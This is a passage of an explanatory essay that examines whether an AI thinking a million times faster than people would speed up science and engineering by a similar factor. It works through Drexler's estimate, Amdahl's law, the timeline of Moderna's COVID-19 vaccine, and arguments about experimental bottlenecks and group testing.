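# Does thinking a million times faster make an AI system a million times more productive at science and engineering?

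## What the claim says and where the factor of a million comes from

The millionfold speedup is the hypothesis that an advanced AI system could do the mental work of a scientist or engineer about a million times faster than a person. The number goes back to *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), the anniversary edition of a book that the American engineer K. Eric Drexler first published in 1986. The hypothesis covers only thinking, but research also involves growing cells, collecting starlight, running programs and putting up buildings, and faster thinking does not by itself make a cell culture grow faster. Writers who accept the idea of very fast machine thinking therefore disagree about how much sooner its results would arrive. Some expect physical processes to limit the speed of research, some expect fast thinkers to make the experiments fast too, and others expect a large gain that is still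 far less than a millionfold.

The *thinking speedup* is how many times faster than a person the machine does the same mental work. The *research speedup* is how many times faster, in calendar time, it reaches the same scientific or engineering result. The claim starts from a thinking speedup of a million, and the research speedup has to be worked out. If people would need ten years to develop a vaccine and the machine develops the same vaccine in one, the research speedup is ten, however much thinking the machine did in that year.

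The gap between these ratios comes from *waiting time*, the time a project spends on anything other than thinking, such as experiments, observation, construction and running programs. How much it slows a project depends on the order of the work. Steps are *serial* when each needs the result of the one before, and *parallel* when they can run at once. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a common routine among its researchers, who launch a batch of experiments overnight and review the results in the morning. Experiments within a batch run in parallel. But the researchers choose Tuesday's batch based on Monday's results, so the batches are serial, and as long as an experiment needs the whole night, two batches take two nights.

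The computing terms *latency* and *throughput* also apply to laboratories. Latency is how long one experiment takes, and throughput is how many experiments a laboratory finishes per day. A laboratory with a thousand incubators has a thousand times the throughput of a laboratory with one, but the same latency, because a culture that needs a day to grow still needs a day. The extra incubators help a fast thinker who has a thousand separate questions, but not one whose second question depends on the answer to the first.

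### Drexler's calculation

Drexler reached the figure in the book's fifth chapter, "Thinking Machines", by comparing the parts of a brain with electronic ones. A synapse, the junction where one nerve cell passes a signal to another, responds in thousandths of a second. The experimental electronic switches of the 1980s responded a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at under 100 metres per second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster, at roughly a third of the speed of light. A device built like a brain, with switches for synapses and wires for nerve fibres, would think about a million times as fast as a brain, because its switches would be idle most of the time while signals travelled down the wires.

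The chapter then raises the figure and lowers it again. Molecular manufacturing, the book's main subject, would let builders fit the brain's circuitry into less than a cubic centimetre. A human brain fills some 1,400 cubic centimetres, so signal paths would be about eleven times shorter and the speedup would pass ten million. But heat limits the speedup, because a device that does a brain's work a million times faster, with the same energy per step, produces heat a million times as fast. Drexler settled on a speedup of one million for a conservative design, a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug that draws 15 megawatts and has three tons of cooling water running through it every minute. These numbers are consistent. Fifteen megawatts is a million times 15 watts, which is close to the usual estimate of 20 watts for a human brain, and that much heat would warm that much water by 70 to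 80 degrees Celsius.

On this account, the machine would do as much design work every ten seconds as an engineer does in a year of eight-hour days. Eight hours a day for 365 days is 2,920 hours, or 10.5 million seconds, and a millionth of that is 10.5 seconds. The figure would be 7.2 seconds for a year of 250 working days and 31.5 seconds for a year of round-the-clock work. At 10.5 seconds per engineer-year, the machine would complete about 340 engineer-years in an hour.

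The arithmetic is sounder than the derivation. Unlike a simple switch, a synapse changes its own response as signals pass through it, and synapses form and disappear over the years, which is a large part of how a brain learns. Drexler conceded this, called the comparison crude, and proposed surrounding each switch with a tiny computer and machinery able to rebuild it. Nobody has made such hardware. The argument also depends on copying the brain's layout, since only then would making the parts a million times faster make the whole a million times faster. A system that thinks differently might need far more steps for the same thought, or far fewer. The estimate of a year of design work in ten seconds covers only work done at a desk. Drexler granted that experiments would slow the machine, though less than one might expect.

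Other writers use different factors. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), repeats the book's estimate that machine superintelligences, machines that outthink people in every field, could probably think at least 10,000 times faster than humans on existing computer hardware. The book reaches this figure through a comparison much like the one above. A transistor can switch a billion times a second and a fast nerve cell fires a hundred times a second, but Yudkowsky and Soares allow a thousand switchings for each nerve impulse. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, uses a figure of 10 to 100 times human speed. Because these factors range from 10 to a million, it is best to take a million as a premise and examine what follows from it.

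### Waits in the machine's own time

We can convert a wait into *subjective time*, the time a person would need to do the thinking that the machine could do during the wait. The term implies nothing about whether the machine experiences anything. If the machine thinks a million times faster than a person, the subjective time is a million times as long as the wait.

| Wait | By the clock | In subjective time |
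|---|---|---|
| A signal from London to New York and back | 0.07 seconds | 19 hours |
| A very short program run | 1 second | 11.6 days |
| A longer program run | 1 hour | 114 years |
| A cell culture | 1 day | 2,700 years |
| Construction of a laboratory | 2 years | 2 million years |
| A survey of the sky | 10 years | 10 million years |

Even the delay in the top row would change how such a machine works, since a colleague on another continent would be most of a day away in the machine's time. While the cell culture is in the incubator, the machine could do as much thinking as one person would in the time from Homer to the present. Much of the disagreement over the research speedup is about whether anyone could put that thinking to use before the result comes in.

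### Clock speed, copies and better thinking

A modern processor runs through about two billion cycles a second, and a nerve cell fires a few hundred times a second at most. That ratio of some ten million doesn't mean computers think ten million times faster than people, because a cycle is one elementary step and a thought takes an enormous number of them. Today's leading AI systems are language models, which produce text as a string of *tokens*, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word. A model that writes 100 tokens a second on such a processor uses 20 million cycles per token.

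Much of that time is spent moving data. According to the chip maker Cerebras (Er 2026, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*), graphics processors, the usual hardware, have to fetch a large model's weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model) from memory again and again as they produce successive tokens, and the speed of fetching limits how fast they can produce them. If a model has to read 100 gigabytes of weights for each token, and its chip can read 8 terabytes a second, it can write a single reply at no more than 80 tokens a second. Doubling the chip's clock speed would not raise that limit. Cerebras gets around the problem by building chips the size of a whole silicon wafer and keeping the weights on them.

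Tokens within one reply are serial work, because each depends on those before it. Replies to different people can be produced in parallel, so a data centre can multiply its throughput by running more copies of a model without any copy thinking faster. This is easy to confuse with a thinking speedup. A million engineers working at ordinary speed for ten seconds would produce a million ten-second fragments of design, but not a long design in which each decision depends on the one before. One engineer thinking a million times faster could produce that long design in the same ten seconds, or do the million engineers' separate tasks in turn. In pure thought, then, one fast thinker can always replace many slower ones, but the reverse is true only when the work can be divided. Drexler wanted both speed and numbers, and borrowed a remark from the computer scientist John McCarthy that if one human-equivalent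 mind fits in a metal skull, ten thousand cooperating ones fit in a building.

Thinking better is different from thinking faster. A better scientist may find an explanation that a worse one would miss at any speed, or pick the one experiment that makes the next nine unnecessary, and so reduce the time spent waiting for results. The two overlap, since a thinker with a thousand years to plan an experiment will presumably plan it better than one with an afternoon. Still, a mediocre engineer given a thousand years may remain mediocre. Taken strictly, the millionfold claim assumes only that the AI does the same mental work, at the same quality, a million times faster.

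### How fast the leading models run

Current AI systems are nowhere near a million times human speed. After Google's Gemini 4 Carbon appeared at the end of October 2026, the *LLM Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, listed it at 89 tokens a second. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ran at 94 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 67, both on their maximum reasoning settings. At a rounded 100 tokens a second and three-quarters of a word per token, a model writes 75 words a second, or 4,500 a minute. People talk at about 150 words a minute, so the model writes about 30 times as fast as a person speaks. A million times the speed of speech would take more than three million tokens a second.

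In August 2026 OpenAI opened a limited preview of a faster mode called Ultrafast, which runs the model GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports a gain of up to eight times for the newer GPT-6 Astra. The fastest entry in the table from Artificial Analysis, a model called Celeris-1, reached 1,581 tokens a second, though the table gives it no intelligence score. That is about 470 times the speed of speech, so the model would have to run some two thousand times faster to reach a million times the speed of speech.

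Tokens per second is a poor measure of thinking. The multiple depends on what the person is doing, since the same 4,500 words a minute is about 19 times the speed of silent reading and 90 times the speed of ordinary typing. Written output can also understate thinking, as when a mathematician thinks hard all afternoon and writes three lines. Models also differ in how many tokens they spend on a problem and how long they take over it. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports that the model generated 54.3 million tokens on the firm's test suite, against a median of 72.6 million for comparable models, yet took 19.2 minutes per task, against a median of 12.6.

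Minutes per task are a closer measure of thinking speed. In *Comparison of Models*, Artificial Analysis calculates them by dividing the number of tokens a model uses on a task by its output speed from request to finish. In a later version of the *LLM Leaderboard*, the top model, Claude Fable 5.2, took 41.5 minutes per task at its maximum setting. To calculate a thinking speedup, someone would also have to time people doing the same tasks to the same quality.

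Cerebras timed whole tasks in both of GPT-5.6 Sol's modes. On GDP-Val, a set of tasks drawn from professional work, Er reports that Ultrafast finished 5.6 times as fast as the standard mode. That is less than half the headline speedup of 14, even though the work was done entirely on computers. If the tokens did come 14 times as fast throughout, and the model used the same number of them, then about 12 per cent of the original time went on something other than generating tokens. That part got no faster, so it took up almost two-thirds of the time in Ultrafast mode. The real split may differ, since 14 is the maximum speedup and Cerebras ran the test on its own product.

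## The view that the physical world sets the pace

A machine may not know how a cell culture will turn out, however much it thinks while the culture grows. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, built an argument on this point in *Thinkism*, an essay he posted on his blog, The Technium, on 29 September 2008. Thinkism is his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues against the idea of an instant Singularity, a moment when machines smarter than people start improving themselves and quickly solve every technical problem. He quotes a scenario in which such a machine works out within hours how proteins fold, orders custom proteins by email, and two days later has a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly says that not much would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared.

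The argument makes two claims, one about information and one about time. The first is that some facts are not in any data that people have so far. Nobody can work out how a cell ages by reading everything biologists have published, because biologists have not yet made the measurements that would settle it. Kelly argues that without a collider, a huge machine that smashes particles together, even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles. That is too strong, since people do find new things in old data, as when the program AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from shapes that laboratories had already measured. But the underlying logic is sound. If two theories predict the same result for every experiment so far, thought alone cannot reveal which is true, and somebody has to do an experiment for which they predict different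 results.

On this view, experiments on living things take days, months or years, and nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Kelly thinks computer simulation only partly avoids the delay, because researchers still have to check simulated cells against real ones, which live at their usual speed. For example, a laboratory mouse lives for two to three years, so finding out whether a treatment lengthens its life takes about that long. If the first result suggests a better dose, and the second a better drug, the three rounds of testing take six to nine years. Extra mice or incubators would not shorten a round.

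Kelly still expected a very intelligent machine to speed up discovery and to ask questions that no person would. The essay gives no estimate of the gain, and making one requires knowing how much of a project consists of thinking.

### Amdahl's law

The formula comes from computing. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share, so the remaining part limits the gain. The same reasoning works for research. Suppose people need one year for a project, and spend a share *p* of that year thinking and the rest, 1 − *p*, waiting. A machine with a thinking speedup of *s* does the thinking in *p*/*s* of a year, and waits exactly as long as the people did. The project now takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* years. The research speedup *S* is the old time divided by the new one:

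S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As *s* grows, the term *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero and *S* approaches 1/(1 − *p*). If waiting takes up a tenth of the project's original time, faster thinking can make the project at most ten times faster.

| Share of time spent thinking (p) | Waiting in a one-year project | Research speedup if s = 10 | If s = 100 | If s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 months | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
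| 90% | 5 weeks | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 3.7 days | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours | 9.9 | 91 | 999 |
| 99.9999% | 32 seconds | 10 | 100 | 500,000 |

The machine would keep half of the millionfold speedup only if a year-long project involved no more than about 32 seconds of waiting, roughly the time taken by 450 messages from London to New York and back. In the upper rows, the exact thinking speedup hardly matters. When *p* is 90 per cent, a machine that thinks 100 times faster than a person gets a research speedup of 9.2, and thinking another ten thousand times faster would raise that only to 10. If the formula is right, Amodei's factor of 100 and Drexler's factor of a million would therefore give similar results in most laboratory sciences. The gap between token speed and whole-task speed in Cerebras's test of GPT-5.6 Sol follows the same pattern.

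Only thinking that holds up the next step of a project counts toward *p*, so *p* is easy to overestimate. Researchers read, plan and write while their experiments run, and doing that thinking faster would not produce results sooner. A biologist may think hard all day on a project where *p* is a tenth, which limits the research speedup to a factor of 1.1.

### The COVID-19 vaccine

The American company Moderna developed its COVID-19 vaccine in a hurry in 2020, and the main dates are public. The vaccine consists of messenger RNA, a molecule that carries genetic instructions, inside tiny particles of fat. The body's cells follow the instructions to make copies of the spike, the protein the virus uses to enter cells, and the immune system learns to recognise it. The spike changes shape as the virus fuses with a cell. The designers wanted to hold it in its earlier shape because doing so had produced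 a better immune response with a related virus's spike. They could do this by replacing two of the protein's building blocks with proline, which is stiffer.

Corbett, Edwards and colleagues (2020) report in *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* that they made this change within 24 hours of the release of the virus's genetic sequence on 10 January. They did it on a computer, with no new experiment to check it. According to Moderna (2020), the company and the US government's Vaccine Research Center settled the vaccine's final sequence on 13 January. Moderna completed the first batch for use in people on 7 February, tested it, and shipped it on 24 February. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Mezher (2020) reported in *FDA issues EUA for Moderna COVID vaccine* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the vaccine for emergency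 use on 18 December, one day after its advisers voted 20 to 0 in favour.

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 10 January to 13 January | 3 |
| Making the first batch | 13 January to 7 February | 25 |
| Testing the batch before shipment | 7 February to 24 February | 17 |
| Shipment to first injection | 24 February to 16 March | 21 |
| Trials in people, and authorization | 16 March to 18 December | 277 |
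| **Total** | | **343** |

Design took 3 of the 343 days, or 0.9 per cent. If it had taken no time, the authorization would have come on 15 December instead of 18 December, a research speedup of 343/340, or 1.009. A machine that designed vaccines a thousand times faster than people would have needed about four minutes, and one that designed them a million times faster about a quarter of a second, but both would have saved about three days.

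The three-day figure doesn't include all the thinking, though. People also had to plan the trials, analyse blood samples and judge the results, and the next step had to wait for some of this work. Suppose that such thinking took up a third of the other 340 days. A machine that did all of it instantly, along with the design, would have cut the project to 227 days, a research speedup of 1.5.

The count also leaves out years of preparation. The designers knew where to put the two prolines because Corbett and colleagues had studied MERS, a related coronavirus, to prepare for an outbreak like this one. In one experiment, they vaccinated mice against MERS twice, three weeks apart, and gave them a lethal dose of the virus four weeks after the second injection. Moderna had also enrolled more than 2,000 healthy volunteers in nine trials of other mRNA vaccines since December 2015. Including this earlier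 work would add a lot of both thinking and waiting to the three days.

Trials in people took four-fifths of the 343 days. Volunteers in the last and largest trial received two doses a month apart. The FDA then looked at safety data on 30,351 people, half of whom the researchers had followed for more than two months after the second dose. To find out whether the vaccine worked, the researchers had to wait for people to fall ill. Among 28,207 participants, 185 who received a placebo developed COVID-19, compared with 11 who received the vaccine, which makes the vaccine 94.1 per cent effective.

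Kelly's point about information applies to that figure. In the mouse experiments, two one-microgram doses had kept the virus from multiplying in the lungs of every animal tested, but nobody could have calculated from this how well the vaccine would protect people. Reasoning alone could not have ruled out harm either. Researchers had linked some older vaccines against measles and RSV, a common lung virus, to worse disease in vaccinated children. To check for the same effect, Corbett and colleagues gave some mice doses too weak to protect them.

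### What researchers wait for

Ordinary biomedical research usually gets less money and attention than a pandemic vaccine, and its waits are often longer. Blekhman, a biomedical scientist, lists many of these waits in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and for some diseases the mice must then grow old before they yield a first useful result. Specialised instruments and reagents, the substances that an experiment uses up, take time to arrive. Shared facilities have waiting lists for expensive equipment. Experiments fail and researchers repeat them. Before any of this, a successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months, and committees have to approve work on people, animals or dangerous microbes.

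Blekhman also applies Amdahl's law. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5 per cent of a project's time, doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5 per cent. Doing them a million times faster would make the research 1.05 times as fast.

Duraisamy, who studies turbulence, made a similar calculation for engineering in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* in November 2025. The essay divides the obstacles to progress into deep thinking, routine work, experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and verification and regulation. AI would mainly speed up the first two. In commercial aviation, Duraisamy supposes that AI could help with perhaps 30 per cent of the work, because companies must also build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours and convince regulators. Even perfect AI would then make the whole process about 1.4 times faster. For pure mathematics,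 where experiments take few resources, Duraisamy puts the share at 90 per cent, which would make progress ten times faster.

These shares are illustrations, and neither scientist measured them. The aviation figure also covers more than research, since it includes retraining pilots and replacing fleets after engineers have a working design. Thinking could make up well over 30 per cent of the design project alone, but it would have to make up 99 per cent for the speedup to reach a factor of 100.

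Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, extend the argument to the whole path from an idea to its use. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) separates the invention of new AI methods from innovation, which means building products with them. Adoption by individuals and firms follows, and then diffusion through society, which may require new laws and new ways of organising a business. Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits on speed at every stage. In their newsletter of the same name, they add that many of these limits lie outside the AI system, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design.

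Much of this concerns how quickly people adopt a technology, which is separate from how much research speeds up. But adoption can also limit research when engineers can learn only from use. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan argues that AI products will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations doing real tasks. Narayanan's slides on the subject give the example of self-driving cars, which took decades. A company that needs to know how its cars behave in rare situations has to wait for those situations to occur, however fast its engineers think, unless it can reproduce them convincingly on a test track or in a simulator.

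### Natural and institutional delays

Some of these waits are *natural delays*, which come from the thing under study, such as the time a mouse takes to grow old. Others are *institutional delays*, which come from rules, budgets and queues, such as the year or more it takes to get a grant. People could choose to shorten institutional delays, and Blekhman thinks doing so would help science more than better AI would. In Blekhman's view, a tool that analyses data ten times faster moves a project forward only slightly, while funding proposals within four weeks of submission would save years. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, the neuroscientist Tim Requarth makes the same point with a comparison from another analysis, in which adding lanes to a motorway does not help because a tollbooth is causing the queue.

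Many institutional delays consist largely of the time other people spend thinking, or the wait for them to start. A paper may wait months for a review that takes a scientist only a day. A fast machine could review it in a fraction of a second, but the decision would come sooner only if the journal accepted the machine's judgement. The same holds for ethics committees and regulators. How much of this delay would remain depends on what people allow the machine to decide, which its thinking speed doesn't affect.

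Many delays have both natural and human causes. Side effects take time to appear, but regulators decide how many weeks of safety data are enough. The wait for infections in a vaccine trial depends on how fast the virus is spreading, but doubling the number of volunteers roughly halves the wait. Rules can also require steps to happen in sequence when they could have happened in parallel. Before Moderna could start its largest trial, it needed second-dose results from its first trial, a safety report from its second, and evidence from animals. This order allows a harm that shows up among the 45 volunteers in the first trial to be caught before the 30,000 in the last are exposed to it.

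To estimate roughly how much time the vaccine project might have saved without such rules, suppose that the largest trial had begun on 7 February, the day Moderna completed its first batch and 28 days after the release of the sequence. With 28 days between doses and 60 days of follow-up, the FDA could have authorized the vaccine after 116 days, about a third of the time it actually took. This estimate is optimistic, because Moderna had made that batch for a trial of 45 people, and very few Americans were catching the virus in February 2020. Changing the rules would have saved far more time than faster design, but even in this shorter project, instant design would have saved only 3 days out of 116, a research speedup of 1.03.

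### When the waiting share changes

A weakness of Amdahl's law is that it treats *p* as fixed. The value of *p* describes the project as people would carry it out, so the formula gives the time a machine would need to do the same project with the same experiments. But a researcher can redesign a project. A year-long project might have ten month-long rounds of experiments and two months of thinking in total. Thinking takes up a sixth of the year, so Amdahl's law limits the research speedup to 1.2. If better planning made eight of the ten rounds unnecessary, a machine that thought almost instantly would finish in two months, a speedup of six. The formula would still be correct for the new project, but it couldn't give the sixfold gain from the old value of *p*.

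Some people who hold this view accept this point. Duraisamy calls the calculation simplistic and says the shares could shift once AI crosses some threshold, perhaps because it helps build tools to deal with the physical obstacles. Narayanan told Cotra that truly convincing simulations would count against a speed limit, as would AI systems that learned from games how to handle more open-ended tasks.

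Blekhman's own example of a fast laboratory is also evidence that a company can remove many delays once it decides to. Capable, a start-up in San Francisco, announced a laboratory that can go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Blekhman points out that only one of the six parts of its platform is the AI that designs the drugs. The company saved time by building its own animal facility, getting its protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. Blekhman reasonably takes this as evidence that the delays were in the laboratory all along. However, a test that ends after a day cannot show what a drug does to an animal over a year.

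The vaccine project had benefited from an earlier redesign of how vaccines are made. According to Corbett and colleagues, producing cell lines and a protein vaccine pure enough for use in people typically takes more than a year, while manufacturers can make vaccines from genetic material in weeks. With the older method, manufacture alone would have taken longer than Moderna's whole project took from sequence to authorization. Researchers had removed most of that wait before the pandemic began, but only after years of laboratory work and trials in people. How far a fast thinker could exceed the limits in the table depends on whether it could find such shortcuts mainly by thinking or would first have to wait for similar experiments.

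## The view that fast thinkers would make experiments fast too

A machine that thinks a million times faster than a person has 2,700 subjective years to think while a cell culture grows for a day. Some writers expect it to spend part of that time finding ways to make the next experiment shorter or unnecessary. They agree with Kelly that experiments take time, but they think experiments could be much faster than they are today.

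### Building the apparatus in minutes

In 1986 Drexler expected experiments to slow a fast-thinking AI system only a little, because it could use assemblers, molecular machines that would build objects from molecules under computer control. With assemblers, the system could build the apparatus for an experiment in minutes and run a million experiments at once.

Faster building reduces latency, whereas running a million experiments at once raises only throughput. If assemblers could build a laboratory in ten minutes instead of two years, that step would become about 100,000 times faster, though ten minutes is still 19 subjective years for the machine. Drexler's argument therefore works best for physics and engineering, where construction makes up much of the wait. Assemblers would not speed up biological processes that an experiment has to wait for, such as aging in mice.

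Nobody has built an assembler. According to the blog post *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, Drexler expected them within 30 years, by 2016. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* reports that most scientists are extremely sceptical of his designs. In June 2026, Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* described his vision as still "far from reality", but reported some progress towards it at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies.

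The company's researchers put carbon onto a silicon surface two atoms at a time, using a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image single atoms by measuring a tiny electric current (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*). Each pair of carbon atoms starts out attached to a tool molecule. The researchers bring the tool and the silicon together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, taking an image after each step, until the pair bonds to a prepared spot and comes off the tool. They use a fresh tool molecule for each pair. They placed nine pairs in the shape of an X, at four degrees above absolute zero.

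Placing a single pair worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. At that rate, nine placements in a row would succeed about half the time, and a hundred in a row about once in a thousand tries. A gram of carbon contains some 50 billion trillion atoms, so an assembler would need a far lower error rate or a way to correct its mistakes. In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) report a large improvement on a related task, removing silicon atoms. Their original tool often deposited carbon instead. Based on calculations of bond strength, they replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon. They also shortened the tool's legs, and the new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts. This is a small example of thought improving an experiment, although the researchers needed the 163 attempts to show the improvement.

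Atoms placed by microscope may be the wrong measure of progress because, as Drexler points out in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, chemistry can build atomically precise structures without anyone placing individual atoms. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* that nature already has programmable factories of this kind. Every cell contains ribosomes, which assemble proteins by following instructions in messenger RNA. This is good evidence that molecular assembly is possible, but weaker evidence that it could produce apparatus in minutes. Yudkowsky and Soares mention algae that double in less than a day. At one doubling a day, a single cell needs 20 days to become a million. Bacteria that double every 20 minutes need almost seven hours to reach a million.

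Somebody would also have to develop assemblers in ordinary laboratories before using them for research. Suppose a research programme would take people a century, and an AI system spends ten years developing assemblers and then finishes everything else in a day. It completes the programme about ten times faster than people would.

### The shortage of scientists

*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, by the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel (2011), defends the idea that a machine able to understand its own design would improve itself until it was far more intelligent than people. One of several objections they answer is that slow experiments would hold the machine back. They concede that some experiments may be impossible to speed up, just as nine women cannot produce a baby in one month, but they doubt that anyone can tell in advance which ones. For example, researchers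 studying how to make chips now wait for a silicon crystal to grow, but a cleverer experimenter might get the same information from tiny, quick experiments.

Loosemore and Goertzel's main argument is that science is unlikely to have reached two separate limits at the same time. They say research projects are short of intelligent and experienced scientists, so they find it implausible that experiments are also running as fast as physics allows. They think that if the number of scientists doubled, some of the newcomers would invent faster methods. They add that companies complain about the cost of research staff and never about nature being too slow.

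However, a laboratory pays for staff and equipment out of the same budget. It buys another microscope when its scientists are queuing for one, and hires when its microscopes stand idle. A well-run laboratory keeps adjusting until an extra dollar would do about as much good spent on either, so it is no coincidence that it ends up short of both. Complaints are poor evidence too, because people tend to complain about prices and rarely about things that money can't change. Some scientists do complain about nature, as Blekhman does about mice that take many months to breed.

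The reply about budgets applies to equipment that laboratories can already buy, but Loosemore and Goertzel are also thinking of methods that nobody has invented. They are very probably right that most experiments today are slower than physics requires. But their argument doesn't show how much slower, because it would be equally valid if the best possible methods were twice as fast as today's or a thousand times as fast.

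Loosemore and Goertzel defend a factor of about 1,000. They say a machine that much faster could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. This is about right for the thinking. Twenty-four hours at 1,000 times human speed is 24,000 hours, or about eight years of eight-hour days, and Einstein published his first paper on relativity nine years after leaving school. But he needed no laboratory of his own. For science as a whole, Loosemore and Goertzel suggest that such a machine might bring a thousand years of progress in one year, provided the speed of experiments did not become a significant factor. Kelly disputes that condition. Loosemore and Goertzel decline to argue for a factor of a million, because they think "no amount of analysis, at this stage, could yield sensible conclusions" about it.

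Loosemore and Goertzel's essay appeared as a book chapter in 2012 with a response by Peter Bishop, a professional futurist. Bishop left the technical details to others and questioned the assumptions. He argued that people might build an intelligent machine without understanding their own minds, and that the machine might not understand itself either, especially if it were a neural network, which learns from examples instead of following a written program. He also objected that Loosemore and Goertzel never say how fast an "explosion" has to be, and called a hundredfold rise in intelligence within some short, undefined time "quite a stretch". He expected machine intelligence to develop further, but thought nobody could know whether it would do so explosively.

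These objections are mostly about whether a very fast machine will exist, and Bishop did not discuss experiments. But the complaint about missing rates also applies to experiments, since Loosemore and Goertzel don't estimate how much shorter any particular experiment could become.

### Thinking in place of testing

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster, an example of Amdahl's law. They argue that research is different because a fast thinker can also shorten the experiments, which correspond to the hour in the shop.

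Fast thinkers could speed up experiments by getting more out of old data. If earlier observations already contain the answer, a new test is unnecessary. They could also find a quicker test that is just as reliable. A vaccine trial, for instance, can measure antibodies after a few weeks instead of waiting for people to fall ill. But researchers must first know that the antibodies predict protection, and finding that out takes at least one slow trial.

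Many quick, unreliable tests can also replace a slow, reliable one. If each quick test is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority result of 25 tests is right about 98 per cent of the time. This works only if their errors are independent. If a drug is safe in mice but harmful in people, 25 mouse experiments may all give the same wrong answer.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest combining several tests in one, which makes the results harder to interpret, but the extra analysis takes a fast thinker little time. They give the example of space probes, which are expensive, so engineers pack in as many instruments as they can and make them controllable from Earth. Scientists can then try new ideas without launching another spacecraft. For biology, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ordering a single bacterium with the genes to make every drug on a list, or one that takes instructions by radio and so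 needs no technician. This would remove much of the delay caused by people, but the bacterium would grow no faster.

Finally, a designer can build something that works whichever answer is right. Yudkowsky and Soares say that GPS engineers designed the system to work with or without Einstein's corrections to its clocks, so they didn't have to settle the question before launch. This is easy when there are two possibilities and a switch can choose between them. It wouldn't help a doctor choosing among a thousand untested drugs for one patient.

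*Think Twice* (2013), a blog post replying to Kelly, adds that experiments could be smaller. Instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa, a physicist could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond inside a microscopic vacuum chamber. Shrinking the experiment would speed it up, but by a smaller factor than the reduction in size. A weight takes about 3.4 seconds to fall 56 metres, roughly the height of the tower, and a thousandth of that time to fall a millionth of the distance.

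### Ten tests in a single day

Planning alone can sometimes turn serial work into parallel work. Suppose that one of 1,000 bottles of liquid is contaminated. A laboratory can mix drops from any group of bottles, incubate the mixture for a day, and see whether the group includes the contaminated bottle. An obvious method is to test half the bottles, then half of whichever group contains the contaminated one, and so on until one bottle is left, which takes ten tests. *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* (2013) gives the general rule that this kind of search needs at most log₂ *N* tests, rounded up, for each faulty item among *N*. Each result determines which group to test next, so the tests are serial and the search takes ten days.

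The same number of tests can give the answer in one day. The laboratory numbers the bottles from 1 to 1,000 and writes each number in binary, as ten digits that are each 0 or 1. The first pool gets a drop from every bottle whose first digit is 1, the second pool a drop from every bottle whose second digit is 1, and so on up to the tenth. All ten pools go into the incubator together. A contaminated pool means the contaminated bottle's number has a 1 in that position, and a clean pool means it has a 0. If the contaminated bottle is number 618, which is 1001101010 in binary, pools 1, 4, 5, 7 and 9 will be contaminated and the rest clean. *A Fast Binary Splitting Approach to Non-Adaptive Group Testing* (2020) mentions designs of this kind among the existing methods.

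The laboratory finishes in a tenth of the time without running any extra tests. With a million bottles, the same method would save 19 days out of 20.

This method works only if there is just one contaminated bottle. If bottles 1 and 2 are both contaminated, the last two pools test positive, just as they would if only bottle 3 were contaminated. The laboratory then needs either more pools or a second day. When many bottles are contaminated, avoiding extra days takes many more tests. According to *Group Testing* (2019), when a fixed share of a very large batch is faulty, no set of pools chosen in advance does better than testing every item singly. The laboratory can use fewer tests if it chooses each pool after seeing earlier results. If one bottle in a hundred is contaminated, it can test pools of 64 and keep halving the contaminated ones, which takes no more than about nine tests per hundred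 bottles. This takes several days, whereas testing every bottle singly takes one.

### When the next step depends on the last

Pooling works because the laboratory can write down every test before it sees any result. Often a researcher cannot do that, because the next test depends on the result of the last one. For example, a chemist makes a molecule, finds that it damages the liver, works out which part of the molecule is responsible and makes another without that part.

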